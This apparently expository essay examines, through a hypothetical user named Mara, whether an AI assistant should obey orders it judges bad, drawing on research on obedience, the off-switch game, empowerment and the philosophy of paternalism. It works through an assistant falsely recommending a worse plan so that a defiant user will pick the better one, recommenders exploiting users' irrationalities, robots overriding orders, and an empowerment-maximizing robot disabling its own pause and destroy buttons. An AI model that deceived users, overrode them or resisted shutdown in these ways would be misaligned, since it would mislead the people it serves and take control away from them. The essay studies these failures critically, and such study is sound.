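| Recommends A | 73% | 27% |
| Says nothing | 12% | 2% |
| Recommends B | Under 1% | Under 1% |

All six predictions follow from two numbers, λ and β, and any of these predictions could be wrong. If Mara refused plan A as often at four units as at two, her choices would refute the constant λ. The earlier model of pure defiance, in which she rejects nine recommendations in ten whatever the stakes, would fit her better. The λ model also implies that she rejects bad advice more reliably than good advice, because rejecting bad advice serves both her interests and her pride.

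If the model is correct, her refusals become informative again, because the point at which she gives in shows how much she values her independence compared with money.

A second safeguard is to look for evidence of λ outside the choices it is meant to explain. Frey and colleagues predict that procedures matter more to people who cannot easily go elsewhere. In a survey they cite, 82 percent of people thought it unfair to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm, but only 63 percent objected to a similar rise when buyers clearly had other options. By the same reasoning, Mara's λ should be larger if her bank builds the assistant into every account than if she can delete it.

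*Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) tried to measure procedural utility through reported well-being. It compared Swiss citizens with resident foreigners, who live under much the same policies but cannot vote on them. Citizens gained more satisfaction than foreigners did from living where voters had more say, which suggests that some of the benefit came from taking part. Designers could likewise ask Mara how satisfied she was with decisions she made with and without advice, or use experimental methods to measure how much she values control.

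Passing these tests would show that λ describes Mara well, but not that an assistant ought to serve it. A compulsive hand-washer may also act on a large and stable symbolic utility, because washing stands for being free of guilt. Nozick accepted that a theory of rationality cannot separate good meanings from bad ones without a further theory of which meanings are admissible. He suggested that many bad meanings would stop influencing people if they knew where those meanings came from. Suppose Mara realizes that the assistant's tone reminds her of a stepfather who controlled her pocket money. If she laughs and repays the debt, λ was a poor guide to what she wants. If she still minds being managed, λ has passed a test that the hand-washer's λ might fail.

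### An incentive to deceive her

Suppose that λ passes every test, and designers build an assistant to maximize Mara's U. None of these authors draws the following conclusion, but it follows from a few lines of arithmetic. The table gives her utility under the original formula and under a revised one, in which she gets the bonus for really making the decision herself.

| What the assistant does | What Mara picks | Bonus for defying advice | Bonus for really deciding herself |
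|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | B | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Falsely recommends B | A | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Says nothing | A | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Under the original formula, the assistant does best by recommending plan B, which it knows to be worse. Mara defies the recommendation, repays the debt and enjoys her independence as well, for a total of 5, compared with 3 if the assistant advises her honestly.

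An assistant that cared only about Mara's finances would have less reason to lie, because it could get the debt repaid by saying nothing. Silence and the false recommendation would each be worth 2 units. If the assistant also counts willfulness as utility, the lie is worth 3 units more than silence. It would then mislead Mara for her own good, as the formula measures it, whereas the robot in the simulated search mission misled its partner for the sake of the mission.

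The problem arises even if Mara is only slightly stubborn. For any positive λ, the lie brings her 2 + λ and the best honest option brings her the larger of 2 and λ, so she gets more from the lie by the smaller of the two. If λ is 0.5, for example, she would happily follow good advice and get 2 units, but she would get 2.5 from rejecting bad advice.

Designers might subtract 3 units for every false recommendation, which would prevent this lie. But if Mara were deciding about her house, with a gap of 200 units and λ at 300, the lie would gain her 200 units, so the penalty would not prevent it. Honesty therefore needs to be a separate constraint on the assistant, since a large enough benefit can outweigh any fixed penalty.

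Under the original formula, even an honest assistant would keep urging Mara to repay so that she could have the satisfaction of refusing, because recommending plan A brings her 3 units and silence brings her 2. Meanwhile, her debt would keep growing. This happens because the formula adds value for defiance but none for a decision that nobody tried to influence.

The revised bonus in the last column removes both incentives. Silence becomes the best option and the false recommendation the worst, because if Mara repays in response to it, she has done exactly what the assistant planned. But this correction requires the assistant to count its own hidden intentions against itself. If λ measures how independent she *feels*, as the well-being version of procedural utility suggests, the false recommendation still works until she finds out.

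Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, studied a related form of exploitation with a simulated video site. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video, such as its genre, appeal to her preferences, and five others, such as cliffhangers, play on her irrationalities. Her chance of finishing the video is

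exp(−Δ<sub>R</sub>² − Δ<sub>p</sub>²)

where Δ<sub>R</sub> is the distance between the video and her preferences, and Δ<sub>p</sub> is the distance between the video and her weaknesses. Only the match with her preferences does her any good. Watching gives her a reward of 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>², on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else.

Gorman and Armstrong tested video recommenders on 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew everything about the users got its videos watched about 77 percent of the time, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of about −2.4. One that always picked the video they would like best got its videos watched only 46 percent of the time, but gave them an average reward of about +3. A recommender that started out knowing only the users' irrationalities did more harm at first than one that started out knowing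 only their preferences. As these two learned more, both came to behave like the one that knew everything. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values.

The exact figures depend on an invented reward scale, and the conclusion depends on a clean division between preferences, which are worth satisfying, and irrationalities, which are not. Mara's defiance does not fit this division. In the λ model, it is a preference. Gorman and Armstrong think preferences are safer for an AI to know than irrationalities, because an AI that knows only what people value must offer them a decent trade. But the assistant can trick Mara only if it knows λ.

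### Forecasts that Mara can refute

The trick would fail if Mara worked out why the assistant kept recommending plan B, because she would realize that it was predicting her. People who resent being steered may also resent being predicted. Suppose she earns the bonus by proving an announced forecast wrong. If the assistant announces that she will repay the debt, she leaves the money idle, and if it announces that she won't, she repays, so every definite forecast she hears is false.

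The assistant might still know exactly what she will do. It could seal a note reading "plan B" in an envelope and then tell her that she will pick plan A. Dostoevsky's narrator expected people to rebel against a table listing all their future actions, but an unpublished table could be perfectly accurate. His rebels would show that people can defeat a forecast they have heard, not that they are unpredictable.

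In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon argued that a published election forecast can come true even though publishing it may change the result by drawing voters toward the favorite or the underdog. Let *f*(*p*) be the share of the vote that a candidate wins after a pollster publishes the forecast *p*. Simon assumed that *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Then at least one forecast satisfies *f*(*p*) = *p*, and a pollster who publishes it will be right. The graph of *f* starts on or above the diagonal line where forecast and result are equal, and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere.

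The same reasoning can apply to Mara. Let *p* be the announced probability that she will repay the debt, and suppose that her actual probability of repaying is

*f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.8*p*

She repays 90 percent of the time if the assistant announces that she certainly won't, and 10 percent of the time if it announces that she certainly will. Setting *f*(*p*) equal to *p* gives 1.8*p* = 0.9, so the self-consistent forecast is 0.5. The assistant could find it by trial and error over many similar decisions. It might announce 0.9 and see her repay 18 percent of the time, then announce 0.18 and see her repay 76 percent of the time, and so on, with each forecast closer to 0.5 than the last.

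This forecast is accurate but nearly useless. The assistant knows exactly how Mara responds to what it tells her, yet the only accurate forecast it can announce is 50%. Milder contrarians allow more informative forecasts. For example, if *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.1*p*, the self-consistent forecast is about 0.82.

If Mara responds with a sudden jump, there may be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose the λ bonus goes to plan A whenever the announced chance of repayment is below one half, and to plan B otherwise. Without noise, Mara always repays in the first case and never in the second, so every probability the assistant could announce is wrong. Adding Boltzmann noise with β at 1 doesn't help, because her chance of repaying still drops from 99 percent to 27 percent at one half and never matches the forecast. Simon's argument would apply only if the bonus shifted gradually as the announced probability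 rose. Critics objected to his use of continuous quantities even for electorates, and it is harder to defend for one person with two options.

This is awkward for designers who want an assistant to be open about how it models its users. If it shows Mara the formula, with λ set at 3, she can prove it wrong by accepting the next recommendation. The designers could add a bonus for defying the formula, but if the assistant showed her the new version, she could defy that too.

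### Could the assistant buy her out?

If Mara's independence is a benefit worth 3 units, a larger benefit can make up for losing it. Suppose the assistant moves her money without asking, repays the card and adds a gift worth 4 units. By the formula, she ends up with 2 + 4 = 6, twice what she got by refusing plan A, so she should be pleased. But she may well be angry and object that the money was not the assistant's to move, and a bigger gift would not answer that objection.

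The formula also gives people more protection the more they enjoy defiance. Mara's easygoing neighbor has a λ of only 0.1, so an assistant that maximized his U would have almost no reason to consult him before taking over his finances. Yet few people would say his money is less his own because he minds less when someone else manages it.

A defender of the formula could make λ so large that no gift would compensate Mara, but she would then have to reject every recommendation whatever the consequences, even one to leave a burning building. Someone who insists on making her own decisions does not usually mean that. She can follow advice repeatedly and still make her own decisions, but under the original formula she gets the bonus only when she refuses.

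The faculty members' resentment is unpleasant, and an economist can reasonably count it as a loss of well-being. But they feel it because they believe the decision was partly theirs to make, and they would have much less to resent if they came to think it wasn't. So measuring how bad they feel cannot settle whether they were entitled to a say.

Nozick raised the related difficulty that counting a person's reasons among the consequences of her act changes those reasons. Mara refused plan A because she thinks the decision is hers, not to gain three units of satisfaction. Any satisfaction she feels comes from having acted on that belief. She is claiming authority over her own money, and the assistant does not answer that claim by finding a way to make her feel independent.

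## When should a machine follow an order it judges to be bad?

Suppose Mara lets the assistant move money in her bank account as well as advise her. It recommends repaying her card debt, but she orders it to leave the money alone. If it obeys, it expects her to end up two units worse off. If it repays the debt anyway, she is two units better off but has an assistant that disobeys her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out what a robot should do here if its only aim is to serve the person who gives the orders.

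### The price of obedience

In their model, a person supervises a robot through a series of decisions. At each step she orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then does whatever it chooses. The robot's reward is the same as hers, but only she knows what she values, so the robot has to learn this from her orders. She sometimes orders something that does not serve her. Each action *a* has a list of features φ(*a*), such as how much money it saves, and her reward is a weighted sum of them:

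reward = θ · φ(*a*)

The robot can see the features but must infer the weights θ. To keep the analysis simple, Milli and colleagues mostly assume that one decision does not affect the next.

They measure the robot's *obedience*, O, which is the probability that it does what she ordered, and its *autonomy advantage*, Δ, which is how much more reward she can expect from the robot's choice than from her own order. A blindly obedient robot has an O of 1 and a Δ of 0, and a robot can have a positive Δ only if it sometimes disobeys.

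The best possible robot averages all the sets of weights she might have, according to how probable her orders make each one, and takes the action that scores highest on that average. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot obeys every order if and only if she is perfectly rational. If she never errs, each order rules out all the weights on which another action would have been better. Her latest order is then the best action on every remaining set of weights, and therefore on their average. If she does err, the robot eventually learns her weights well enough to recognize her mistakes and gains by correcting them, so its obedience falls toward the share of her orders that are optimal.

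Milli and colleagues model a person's mistakes with the Boltzmann formula, but they divide by β where this text multiplies. Their β of 0 therefore means perfect rationality, and their β of 2 is 0.5 here. Suppose β is 1 and someone is two units better off under plan A. She mistakenly orders the other plan about 12 percent of the time. A robot that has learned her weights overrules those orders, which gains her about 0.24 units per decision on average.

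Overruling a willful Mara appears to bring a much larger benefit. Suppose the assistant has learned from some other source that plan A is two units better than plan B, and she orders plan B nine times in ten. It would obey her one time in ten, and its autonomy advantage would be 1.8 units per decision. Milli and colleagues point out that disobedience eventually brings the largest benefit with people whose orders are worst, although the robot learns more slowly from them because their orders are noisier evidence.

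The best robot may also disobey before it has learned much. For example, the assistant that never considered defiance would overrule Mara's first two orders to leave the money alone and obey the third, because it would take three refusals to change its estimate of which plan she preferred.

A simpler robot uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the weights that make her orders most probable, and ignores any initial belief about what people usually want. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot obeys her first order if at least one robot that infers weights would obey it. A wrong value of β also doesn't change how it acts. For both reasons, they prefer it to the supposedly optimal robot, which has neither property.

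### An order that no weights can justify

All these robots do what would be best for someone with a particular set of weights. It follows that they never carry out an order that is not the best action on any weights their model allows. Milli and colleagues illustrate this lemma with three actions that have two features each:

| Action | Features | When it is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1) | The weights add up to less than 0 |
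| 2 | (0, 0) | Never, except in a three-way tie when the weights add up to 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | The weights add up to more than 0 |

If the human orders action 2, the robot does something else, and repeating the order will not help.

Mara could easily run into this problem. Suppose the assistant's model has a single feature, money, and she orders it to repay half the debt as a compromise. Repaying everything is worth 2 units of money, half is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. If she likes money, repaying everything is best, and if she dislikes it, repaying nothing is best. Whatever weight she puts on money, half is never the best amount, so the assistant will never carry out her compromise.

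Whether the assistant follows her original order depends on how the designers set the weight on money. If they fixed it as positive, on the assumption that everyone wants more money, plan B is never best, and the assistant will repay the debt however often she forbids it. If they let the weight be negative, the assistant can follow her order, but only by inferring that she dislikes money. This inference then affects other decisions. If she next orders the cheaper of two phone contracts, which would save her one unit, the assistant signs her up for the more expensive one. Her order about the debt had twice as much at stake, so the maximum likelihood estimate still implies that she dislikes money.

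### Willfulness as a missing feature

Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when a robot's list of features is wrong. In each round the human chose among ten actions, and by default her reward depended on ten features, with weights and features drawn at random. She chose with a β of 0.5 in this text's terms, and the robot used maximum likelihood. Some robots' models included irrelevant features, and others lacked features she cared about.

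Milli and colleagues found that robots with extra features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct model. They still did better than blindly obedient robots, and they eventually gained as much as a robot with the correct model. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and their Δ could be negative, meaning she would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot with a missing feature explains her orders using only the features it has, so it gets those features' weights wrong and overrules her because of that error.

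Mara's willfulness can be such a feature. If λ, the value she puts on going against advice, is 3 as before, plan B is better for her by one unit. An assistant that counts only the money will repay the debt and calculate that she has gained two units, when she has actually lost one.

The simulations suggest that designers should include a feature for going against advice even if most users do not care about it. An assistant working for Mara's easygoing neighbor would gradually learn that his weight on it was close to zero, and until then would obey him only a little more than necessary. But if designers keep adding features, almost any order will be best on some set of weights. A maximum likelihood robot will then follow almost any first order, though a model that flexible is empty as a theory of Mara.

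Even with a complete list of features, reward in this model depends on the state of the world and on what the robot does, but not on what the human ordered. Mara can therefore value a plan because it goes against advice, but she cannot value having her order obeyed. If λ is 1 instead of 3, plan B is worth 1 and plan A is worth 2, so the assistant overrules her and records a gain of one unit, without counting her objection that the order was hers to give.

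Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect a missing feature. The robot first obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it ever received. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always have obeyed. If the robot would have disobeyed too many of the orders, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgment. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

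The test works because a model with too few features cannot explain many orders. If a robot tracks only one feature, only the actions with the most or the least of it can come out best, so the robot can explain at most two orders in ten. But Mara usually has only two plans to choose from. If the weight on money can be negative, the assistant can explain each of her orders. She then passes the test with a perfect score, and the assistant concludes that she hates money. If the weight must be positive, every order for plan B fails the test, and the assistant rightly keeps obeying her.

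The trial may also fail to reveal Mara's willfulness. An assistant that quietly obeys gives her nothing to defy, so she may order sensible things throughout. The assistant then concludes that its model is sound, begins to overrule her, and encounters her willfulness for the first time. To avoid this, it would have to advise her during the trial while still obeying her, and keep testing its model afterwards.

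*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops a related method, in which a robot continually estimates how well *any* of its hypotheses explains what a person does. It found that this helped a robot arm recognize input it could not explain. But the method does not distinguish a mistake about what the person wants from a mistake about how she chooses. In Mara's case, it would not show whether she values independence or refuses advice by mistake. An assistant that obeys when its hypotheses explain her behavior poorly does not need to know which is true.

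Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, because they have poor models of people, but that in the long run they should decide intelligently when to obey. By this reasoning, an assistant with a good enough model of Mara should stop deferring to her.

### Asking first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that makes the proposals itself. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow it or press the off switch. If she is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she stops the robot only when its plan would be bad for her. If she makes mistakes, and the robot's belief about the plan's value to her is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

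σ² × (how strongly her permission responds to the plan's value) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules its best guess)

The robot is more willing to wait when it is uncertain about what she wants, and less willing when she makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not show the child a big red off switch. A purely defiant Mara is in the toddler's position. If she vetoes nine proposals in ten regardless of their value, the first term is zero. With μ at 2, waiting loses 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 units, the same amount that the other robot gained by disobeying her, so the assistant does better to repay the debt without asking. If she gave in when the stakes were high, a sufficiently uncertain assistant would have a reason to ask.

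People can lose control of a robot like this without making any mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one stage, the shape she wants needs a block at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were working alone. If it initially gives her shape a 30 percent probability and she puts a block at the side, that probability rises only to 46 percent, however rational the robot takes her to be. The robot then adds a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the result is the same.

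Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes the person chooses her actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put her block on top to remove any doubt, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants the first shape. They prove that for a certain class of tasks, this reasoning lets a person convey any goal in one step, whatever the robot believed beforehand. It would also help Mara, who knows that the assistant expects her to want the debt repaid. Someone who did want that would be unlikely to order the opposite, so the assistant would leave her money alone after one order instead of three. But its reason would still be that it had inferred that idle money was her goal.

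### Protecting choices without guessing goals

Another line of research has the machine protect a person's ability to get whatever she might want, instead of trying to infer what she wants. It grew out of an information-theoretic measure called *empowerment*, roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures someone can bring about by her actions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, where the one with a key has more empowerment even if it never leaves.

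Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared a robot that maximized a person's empowerment with one that inferred her goal. In their simulated grid, heavy blocks trapped the person, and the robot could move them. When four blocks surrounded her and the goal-inferring robot had to choose between two candidate goals, one of them correct, it always succeeded and was the faster of the two robots. When neither candidate was her real goal, it succeeded 55 percent of the time, while the empowerment-maximizing robot always succeeded. The goal-inferring robot sometimes put a block on the place she was trying to reach, and she then stood next to it, unable to do anything that would correct the robot.

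Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an automated copilot. They landed successfully 33 percent of the time when the copilot's reward included a rough measure of empowerment, compared with 17 percent when it did not. But when the reward weighted empowerment too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in stable flight can still go anywhere. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) calls a similar outcome a "safety trap", in which a system avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves what the person wanted.

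Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, base their measure on goals instead of distinguishable futures. They list the goals a person might conceivably have and ask, for each one, how likely she would be to attain it if she had it, given her own habits and mistakes and the machine's behavior. Her power is then

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)<sup>ζ</sup>

where *C*(*g*) is her chance of attaining goal *g*, discounted for delay, and the sum covers all her possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than chancy ones, and they suggest setting it at 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different prizes, has none.

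Under this objective, Mara has two possible goals, a repaid debt and idle money. If the assistant carries out whichever order she gives, her chance of reaching each goal is 1, and her power is log₂ 2, or one bit. If it always repays the debt, her chance is 1 for the repaid debt and 0 for idle money, and her power is zero. The assistant should therefore follow her order. It doesn't have to decide whether she made a mistake, likes idle money or refuses to be managed, and the calculation doesn't include the two units by which plan A is better. The neighbor who doesn't mind being managed also has one bit at stake, so he gets the same protection as Mara, which he did not get when λ measured how much people enjoy defiance.

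In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a simulated robot with this kind of objective in a small grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without any information about where the person wanted to go.

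The metric also gives the assistant a reason to check orders before acting on them. Suppose Mara makes a mistake in 10 percent of her inputs and her discount factor is 0.99 per step, so each delay slightly reduces the value of getting what she meant. If the assistant acts on her first order, her discounted chance of getting what she meant is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, the chance rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly because of the delay and the risk of a mistaken answer, so the assistant asks only once. Asking makes no sense under the older empowerment measure, which doesn't account for human error.

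These questions don't depend on whether the order is wise. The assistant would ask Mara to confirm either plan A or plan B, and she may resent that less than being asked only when she picks the worse plan. Heitzig and Potham also show that the assistant would do better to commit in advance to a rule, such as acting once she has confirmed, because people can plan better when they know how a machine will respond.

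The metric does not specifically protect Mara's decision about the debt. It treats a person's power as a single total, so a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. The assistant could take the decision about the debt away from her, which removes one bit, and give her a new choice among three holidays, which adds about 1.6 bits. By the formula, she has gained power. She might reply, as she did to the gift of four units, that it was not the assistant's place to make the exchange.

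### Orders that give up future options

Now suppose Mara gives an order she cannot take back. Tired of hearing about the debt, she tells the assistant to lock the money away for five years in an account that pays no interest. Without the lock, she can decide each month whether to repay the debt, which gives her one bit of power a month. Being able to lock the money adds a third option, so her power in the first month rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. But if she locks it, she has nothing to decide about the money in the remaining 59 months and loses one bit in each.

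If the assistant simply adds up Mara's bits over the five years, it should offer her the lock only if the chance of her using it is below 1 percent. Heitzig and Potham's full formula also discounts later months and penalizes periods of low power more heavily than a plain sum does, but they expect the same kind of result. They write that an assistant that cares about a person's future power would provide the means of self-harm only if it believed the person would most probably not use them, so Mara would have the option only while she seemed unlikely to want it.

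This seems to conflict with their claim that the assistant always obeys in the end, because she could not attain her goal otherwise. The two claims rest on different assumptions. In the confirmation example, the assistant cares only about her present power, and the story ends when it carries out the order, so obeying does her no harm later. Once it also cares about her power in later months, it has a reason not to carry out an order that closes off options. Even plan B gives it a small reason, since the interest leaves her with less to spend next year.

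A metric that counts attainable goals affects more than self-defeating orders, because it treats having a child, taking a vow and locking an account all as a loss of options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) develop a version of empowerment that works in more complex environments. They acknowledge that a family with a new child has far fewer vacation options, and that nobody wants assistants to get in the way of people having children. They prove that, under certain assumptions, greater empowerment guarantees people a higher minimum reward. But this guarantee applies to the average over all the goals people might have, assuming those goals are evenly spread, so it doesn't protect a family whose particular goal closes off many others.

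The same reasoning applies to orders about the assistant. The most obvious way for Mara to declare her independence would be to delete it. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases it disables only the destroy button, because a person who destroys a helpful robot loses its help forever. In one set of calculations, the robot's help raised a person's power from 90 bits to 100. Unless she was very unlikely to destroy the robot, it disabled the pause button too if her chance of pressing pause at each step was about one in eleven or higher. Mara would therefore find it hard to dismiss an assistant that considered itself very useful.

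Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground, where the assistant learns about a person's goals and gives more weight to the ones she probably has. This would help the family once the assistant learned that they wanted a child. It would help Mara much less at first. If the assistant is 98 percent sure that she wants the debt repaid, always repaying it reduces her power by about 0.03 bits instead of a whole bit. Her order to leave the money alone would have almost no protection until she had repeated it often enough to change the assistant's estimate of what she wants.

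## Does a person have a right to choose badly?

If an assistant weighs Mara's order by how likely it is to reflect her goals, the order has almost no protection the first time she gives it. A right would protect the order from the start, however confident the assistant became that she was wrong. Philosophers call interfering with people's choices for their own good *paternalism*, and they were debating when it is acceptable long before computers existed.

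### Sovereign over oneself

The usual starting point is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), where he writes that "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Applied to Mara, his argument has two premises:

1. Nobody may force an adult to do anything except to prevent harm to others.
2. Leaving her money idle harms nobody but Mara.

It follows from Mill's conclusion that nobody may force her to repay the debt. But Mill thought a person's own good was a strong reason to argue or plead with them. The assistant may therefore keep recommending plan A, but it may not move the money.

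Dworkin points out in *Paternalism* that Mill's principle makes two claims: that preventing harm to others can justify compulsion, which almost everyone accepts, and that a person's own good never can. Mill was a utilitarian, so he had to defend the second claim by its consequences. He argued that people usually know their own interests better than officials do, and that they develop judgment by using it. He also expected people of independent character to rebel against anyone who forced them to be prudent, and to make a show of doing the opposite. This is much like what Brehm called reactance a century later.

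These are good reasons for a general policy of leaving people alone, but they don't apply very well to Mara. The assistant knows more about her debt than she does, and she agrees that it does. If forcing her to repay would do more good than harm on this occasion, a defense based on consequences can't justify leaving her alone.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, based the defense on ownership instead. The life that someone puts at risk is his own, so he should decide what happens to it, even if he decides badly. This argument applies only if the decision is really his. Mill had imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man is then warned and still wants to cross, the passer-by must let him.

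Feinberg developed this example into a theory of soft paternalism. Under this theory, we may interfere with a self-harming choice only if it is not sufficiently informed or voluntary, though we may also interfere temporarily to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows interference with informed and voluntary choices.

In Feinberg's *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a patient named Roe asks his doctor for a drug, and the doctor refuses because it will harm him. If Roe denies that the drug is harmful, he is wrong about the medicine, and the state may back the doctor. But suppose Roe understands the facts and answers, "That's just what I want. I want to harm myself." Feinberg thinks this request is odd enough to create a presumption that something is wrong with Roe, since most people who hurt themselves for its own sake are not choosing freely. He argues that Roe can overturn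 the presumption by convincing an impartial panel that his choice is voluntary. The panel may not consider whether the choice is wise, and if Roe convinces it, the state must not stand in his way.

*Harm to Self* lists what a perfectly voluntary choice would require, and most of the list is easy to apply to Mara.

| A perfectly voluntary chooser | Mara, choosing plan B |
|---|---|
| Is competent | Yes |
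| Acts without coercion or duress | Yes, since nobody has threatened her |
| Is free of subtle manipulation | Yes, if the assistant gave its honest opinion |
| Is not ignorant or mistaken about the facts | Yes, she checked the figures |
| Is free of temporary distortions such as rage, fatigue, pain or haste | Only if she is calm |

Feinberg doubts that people often pass every test, and he is especially doubtful about the one that excludes strong passions. Someone who stops doing favors for a person who has wronged him may well be angry, but he still acts voluntarily. So Mara's irritation doesn't make her choice involuntary.

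Feinberg requires a choice to be voluntary enough, and the standard rises as the harm becomes graver, more likely or harder to reverse. If a man is about to put cherry jam on his toast in the belief that it is strawberry, a friend might mention it but has no right to grab the knife. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, the friend must stop him and find out whether he knows what it is. Mara's refusal costs her some interest, and she can repay the debt whenever she likes, so almost any competent refusal should do. Her order to lock the money away for five years would have to meet a higher standard. An assistant following Feinberg might make her confirm the order on a calmer day, but would then carry it out, whereas the assistant that protected her future options had a reason to refuse it altogether.

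The assistant may not raise the standard merely because it thinks Mara's independence isn't worth two units. Feinberg says this would give weight to someone else's judgment of what is worthwhile instead of hers, which he regards as a compromise with hard paternalism, though less extreme than hard paternalism itself. The assistant may raise the standard if Mara doesn't know of a cheaper way to get what she wants, such as drawing up her own repayment plan. If she hears about that and still prefers plan B, the assistant has to let her proceed. Feinberg allows one exception, for preferences so bizarre that they suggest insanity. This exception is risky for willful people, because an onlooker who can't see the point of a choice may quickly decide that the chooser is ill.

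### Being right and being entitled

Seana Shiffrin's "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000) gives a different account of what is wrong with paternalism. Shiffrin assumes that some matters are a competent adult's to control. Someone else acts paternalistically if he takes over such a matter because he thinks he can judge it, or act on that judgment, better than the adult can. Shiffrin concludes that putting his agency in place of the adult's is an insult, even if he is right about what is good for that adult.

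LSE's *Identity Threat* applies Shiffrin's idea to a case in which Tina thinks she is better than Ursula at choosing where Ursula should study, and acts on that belief. Ursula may well agree that Tina is the better judge of schools, but she can still resent what Tina did, because knowing more about schools does not entitle Tina to guide Ursula's life.

Mara could say the same to her assistant. She accepts that it is right about the two units, but she doesn't accept that this gives it authority over her account. Shiffrin's argument fits willful choices better than Mill's because it doesn't depend on Mara knowing best. It also explains why a gift of four units would not have satisfied her.

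The program may not be able to insult Mara, because an insult seems to require someone who looks down on her, and a program may have no opinion of her at all. Her complaint could be against the designers, who decided in advance that the program's estimate should override her orders. Or she could say that losing control of the decision wrongs her, whatever the motive, and then it wouldn't matter whether the program has attitudes.

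A right to decide would mean little if it covered only good decisions. Jeremy Waldron defended this claim in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981). One of his examples is a man who wins a fortune fairly in a lottery, spends it all on racehorses and champagne, and refuses to give anything to a desperately deserving charity. He acts badly, and others may tell him so, but they may not take the money from him. Waldron's argument is roughly this:

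1. Rights protect people's choices in areas that matter to how they live.
2. In those areas, many of the available options are morally wrong.
3. A right that covered only the permissible options would leave people with few important choices to make.

So a right to choose must protect some wrong choices. Waldron was writing about moral wrongs, but the argument works at least as well for foolish choices that harm only the chooser.

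Mara's decision can therefore be both hers to make and bad. The assistant may leave her money alone without finding three hidden units of independence or pretending that plan B has merits. She still can't cite her right as a reason to think plan B is better. Her critics could use Waldron's first premise against her, since one month's interest hardly shapes a life. But control over one's own money does, and Mara would lose much of that control if someone else could overrule her whenever the stakes were small.

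### The case for forcing people

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly rejects the idea that autonomy is inviolable. She draws on behavioral economics and social psychology to argue that people often choose irrationally and so defeat their own goals. Stopping them would then help them get what they want. She would let the state use coercion if the behavior works against people's long-term goals, the measure would be effective, its benefits would exceed its costs, and no more efficient measure is available. Her best-known example is banning cigarettes.

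Mara has made no error for Conly to correct. She knows what plan B costs, and if running her own affairs is one of her long-term goals, forcing her to repay would defeat it. Conly's argument applies much better to choices that result from ignorance, slips or weakness of will, which look like Mara's from the outside.

That resemblance is a problem for lawmakers, however. Suppose a bank uses the idle cash of 100 customers to pay down their card debts. Ninety-eight had left it there by mistake, and gain two units each. The other two had done it willfully and value their independence at three units, so each loses one unit overall. The total gain is 194 units. If the bank has no better method, such as letting customers opt out, Conly's conditions favor the sweep, and the two willful customers are worse off because of everyone else's mistakes. A law has to treat large groups alike. An assistant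 deals with one person at a time and can ask her what she meant, so it has less excuse for assuming she is like most people.

Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, goes further than Conly, because he would sometimes override choices that contain no error. Suppose young hikers go into the woods in hunting season without bright clothing because they enjoy the risk of being shot. Feinberg could support a law requiring red clothes on the grounds that some hikers don't know the danger, the public pays the hospital bills, or the hunters would feel remorse. Arneson removes these reasons by assuming that every hiker knows the danger and has insurance, and that the hunters would feel no remorse. He still thinks the law is obviously sensible, so the harm to the hikers must be enough to justify it.

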